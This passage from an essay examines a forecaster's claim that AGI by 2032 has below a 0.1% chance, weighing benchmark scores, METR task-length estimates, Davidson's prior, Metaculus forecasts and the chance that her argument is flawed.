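Even if Bouchard is right that language models will not become AGI, somebody could invent a better method. She expects this to happen eventually, but thought it extremely unlikely that a new method would go from first idea to working AGI within seven years.

A reader who agreed with her about language models replied with a thought experiment, in which someone in 2018 hears a forecast about an approach known only from a paper or two. Within seven years, people will have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the approach and written 40,000 papers about it. Systems built on it will pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new Olympiad problems. The best AI of 2018 couldn't pass a science test for 13-year-olds, and the listener would surely have called the forecast extremely unlikely, yet it roughly describes what happened.

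Bouchard answered that the example fails whether or not language models lead to AGI. If they do, seven years have not been enough, and her opponents expect it to take another two to seven, for a total of nine to fourteen. If they don't, the example shows that AI can improve a great deal in seven years, which she already knew, but not that it can improve enough to reach AGI.

The reader claimed only that seven years is within the range of reasonable guesses, and her answer rebuts the stronger claim that seven years will probably be enough. He said he would not have objected if she had put the chance at "below 20%". When he pressed her for a reason, she said her view was "just an intuition" from watching progress in AI, and that she had never put a number on this step.

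She offered other comparisons that suggest a longer wait. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made neural networks popular, came about four decades after backpropagation, the standard way of training them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said that his 2022 plan for human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. Richard Sutton, another prominent researcher with a 2022 plan, gave a 25% chance that people would understand intelligence by 2030. Bouchard regards such dates as goals, not forecasts, and it is unclear whether Sutton meant a working system. But if his 25% deserves any weight, it is hard to reconcile with 0.1%.

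These comparisons also depend on the starting date. Backpropagation was known for decades before computers were fast enough for it, but a new method would have fast computers from the beginning. The reader added that the right idea may already be ten years old, in papers that few people have read. On that view, the important interval is from the first impressive result to AGI, which could be much shorter than seven years.

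Bouchard said the chance that somebody has already had the right idea "seems basically unknowable to me". But she also put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%. If there is a 20% chance that the idea already exists, the chance of developing it into AGI by then must be below 0.5% for her forecast to hold. As Muehlhauser argued, it is inconsistent to claim ignorance and also set such a firm limit.

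### ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of progress

In the 2030 post and the discussion below it, Bouchard named ARC-AGI-2 as a test that would show whether AI was progressing towards AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rules that turn one grid in each pair into the other, then apply them to a new grid. Models at the time scored close to zero. Bouchard said that a high score would show incremental progress towards AGI, and that several more years without one would show slow progress or none. She also said that no score, "even a score of 100%", would show that a system is AGI.

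Ben West replied that exponential growth at first looks like a series of zeros followed by small scores. The best score had gone from 0.8% to 4% in about a year. Bouchard answered that someone who eats one sandwich today and two tomorrow has also doubled their consumption, and that what matters is whether the growth continues.

It did continue. Bouchard told readers in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025) to watch the scores on this test and later on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver must learn unfamiliar interactive games. The ARC Prize Foundation runs both tests. The table gives scores from the discussion of Bouchard's post, from Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, and from the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and earlier reports.

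| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 0% |
| April 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% |
| January 2026 | Best system | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |

An average person scores about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, though every puzzle was solved by at least two of the roughly 400 people tested. People can solve all of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the setup that the foundation uses to compare all companies' models, and 99.9% with software that includes memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

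In May 2025 Bouchard wrote that she would not be surprised if the best ARC-AGI-2 score was still below 60% on 1 January 2026. The best score on that date was 54%, but it passed 60% within seven weeks. By her own standard this is progress towards AGI, and it came less than a year after the post about AGI by 2030.

Bouchard has reasons for giving the scores less weight. In January 2026, after the best score reached 54%, she quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had lost trust in benchmarks because companies train their models on material very similar to the tests. She did not know whether companies had done this with ARC-AGI-2. She preferred to measure whether AI makes money for the businesses that use it, an idea she had raised in April 2025, before the scores went up.

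The caveat about a perfect score is sound, because solving the puzzles is only one of many things an AGI could do. But if several years of low scores would have supported her forecast, a high score has to count against it, though perhaps only slightly. For example, if she had thought there was a 20% chance of a score above 80% within a year, seeing one could raise her probability of AGI from 0.1% to at most 0.5%.

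Another of her expectations has done worse. In October 2025 she did not expect rapid improvement on "agentic" tasks, in which an AI works through many steps by itself, because developers had no large datasets to train on. METR, which tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* puts this at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. That improvement was rapid, though these are mostly well-defined software tasks, so the results don't show that AI can do a whole job.

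### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even if Bouchard's reasoning seems convincing, someone who accepts it should not adopt its probability unchanged. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) explain why in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about estimates of very unlikely disasters. An argument that gives an event a tiny probability does so only if the argument is sound. The full probability also has to include the case where it is not:

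P(event) = P(event, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument gives AGI by 2032 a probability of 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the probability would be 10%. The overall probability is then (95% × 0.01%) + (5% × 10%), or about 0.51%. This is about fifty times the argument's original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so replacing the 0.01% with zero would barely change the total.

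The 5% is close to Bouchard's own stated doubt, since she was "upwards of 95%" confident that the chance of AGI by 2032 was below 0.1%. If her argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, the overall chance stays below 0.1% only if AGI by 2032 has less than about a 2% chance even when the argument fails. She may have meant that the 0.1% already included all her doubts. In that case, she would need to be much more than 95% sure of her argument, or think AGI by 2032 very unlikely even if it fails.

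One objection is that the last two inputs are guesses. With a 1% chance of a flaw and a 2% chance of AGI in that case, the total is only 0.03%. With 10% and 20%, it is 2%. The formula can't be used to determine which total is right, but it does show that someone who claims 0.01% has to believe either that a flaw is very unlikely or that AGI would still be very unlikely if there were one.

A critic could also use the formula to raise the probability of anything, including Jill Stein becoming president. But the case against Stein is unlikely to contain a hidden mistake, because the evidence includes opinion polls and a long record of minor-party candidates losing elections. Nobody has a comparable record of attempts to build AGI by new methods in seven years. A forecast based on a law of nature would be even less likely to contain such a mistake, but Bouchard does not claim that one rules out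 AGI.

Bouchard's arguments are not independent. Those about data efficiency, novelty and the limits of scaling all depend on the assumptions that AGI must learn much as people do and that current methods can't be adapted to do so. If either assumption is wrong, most of the arguments become weaker. A flaw would be less serious if there were five arguments that were each enough to rule out AGI by 2032, and each had an independent 20% chance of being flawed. The chance that all five failed would then be 0.03%.

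### A prior and a crowd

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of AGI while deliberately ignoring how close current systems seem to it. It treated each year since AI research began in 1956 as a failed attempt. If the chance of success was 1 in 300 in the first year and fell slightly with each failure, it would be about 1 in 364 a year after 64 years. That gives about a 4% chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036. Davidson also counted rapid growth in researchers and computing as more attempts per year, and his central estimate was 8%.

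The Metaculus figures come from a crowd of forecasters who have seen the evidence. The dates below are median forecasts from the site's list of questions in July 2026.

| Forecast | What counts as AGI | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchard | Matches people in learning speed, reliability, adaptability and creativity | Below 0.1% by 2032 |
| Davidson | Does virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost | 8% by 2036 |
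| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a few set tests of conversation, language, mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including a long conversation and assembling a complicated model car | October 2032 |

Bouchard's definition is probably the hardest to meet, so her probability should be the lowest, but the definition may not explain a difference this large. A median of October 2032 implies about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of that year. To accept that figure and still agree with Bouchard, someone would have to put the chance of AGI in her sense by then at less than 1 in 500, even if AGI in the forecast's sense had arrived.

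Bouchard would instead reject the Metaculus figure. She objects that the site's users overlap heavily with the effective altruism community, so their forecasts are not independent of the views she is criticising. She noted in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* that the Metaculus date had moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. By July 2026 it had moved earlier again, to 2032, so neither shift is much of a trend.

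The complaint about the crowd doesn't apply to Davidson's prior. If his 8% is spread evenly over the period it covers, it gives about 3.6% for seven years. To lower that to 0.1%, Bouchard's evidence has to be about 37 times as likely if AGI does not arrive by 2032 as if it does. Silly mistakes in hangman aren't such strong evidence, because the models of 2025 might well make them in either case. The models of 2018 made far worse mistakes, and AI won Olympiad gold seven years later. Her stricter definition and her evidence about learning speed could each justify part of the reduction, but about 1% would be much easier to defend than 0.1%.

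### What should change people's minds before 2030

Bouchard agreed in the discussion that significant improvement in the areas where AI does badly would make her think AGI was closer. The table lists results that people could check by the end of 2029.

| Area | Should make Bouchard less confident | Should make people who expect AGI by 2032 less confident |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | AI learns newly released games and unfamiliar jobs about as quickly as people do | Each new skill still needs a large, specially made dataset |
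| Work | Businesses hand over whole jobs, including ones where software can't grade the results | AI remains an assistant that needs frequent correction |
| Driving | Driverless services spread to most large cities, with remote help rare | They stay in a few dozen cities and still depend on remote staff |
| New methods | A new approach gets from first results to wide use in two or three years | Several promising approaches stall |
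| Resources | Models keep improving quickly with little extra data or electricity | Progress slows as developers run short of either |

The entries on work are close to Bouchard's preferred test, and the results so far give her some support. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Bouchard also expects the prices of AI companies to crash and thinks people should count this as evidence against near-term AGI. A crash would be weak evidence, because investors can overpay for a technology that keeps improving.

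The same evidence should move someone who thinks AGI by 2032 is almost impossible by far fewer percentage points than someone who thinks it is as likely as not. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI will learn new games as fast as people do by 2029 if AGI will arrive by 2032, and a 12% chance if it won't. If AI does learn that fast by 2029, someone who gave AGI by 2032 a 50% chance should move to 83%, but someone who gave it 0.1% should move only to 0.5%. If it doesn't, they should fall to about 31% and 0.05%. Someone who started at 0.1% would need five independent positive results of this strength to get above 50%.

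Some people who expect AGI soon think it is especially likely to arrive in the years up to about 2030, because spending on computing and researchers can't keep growing at its recent rate. If they are right about this and AGI has not arrived by then, they should push their forecasts later by more than the number of years that have passed. Bouchard's first forecast will then have been correct that AGI would not exist, but people will still have to argue about whether it is "imminent".
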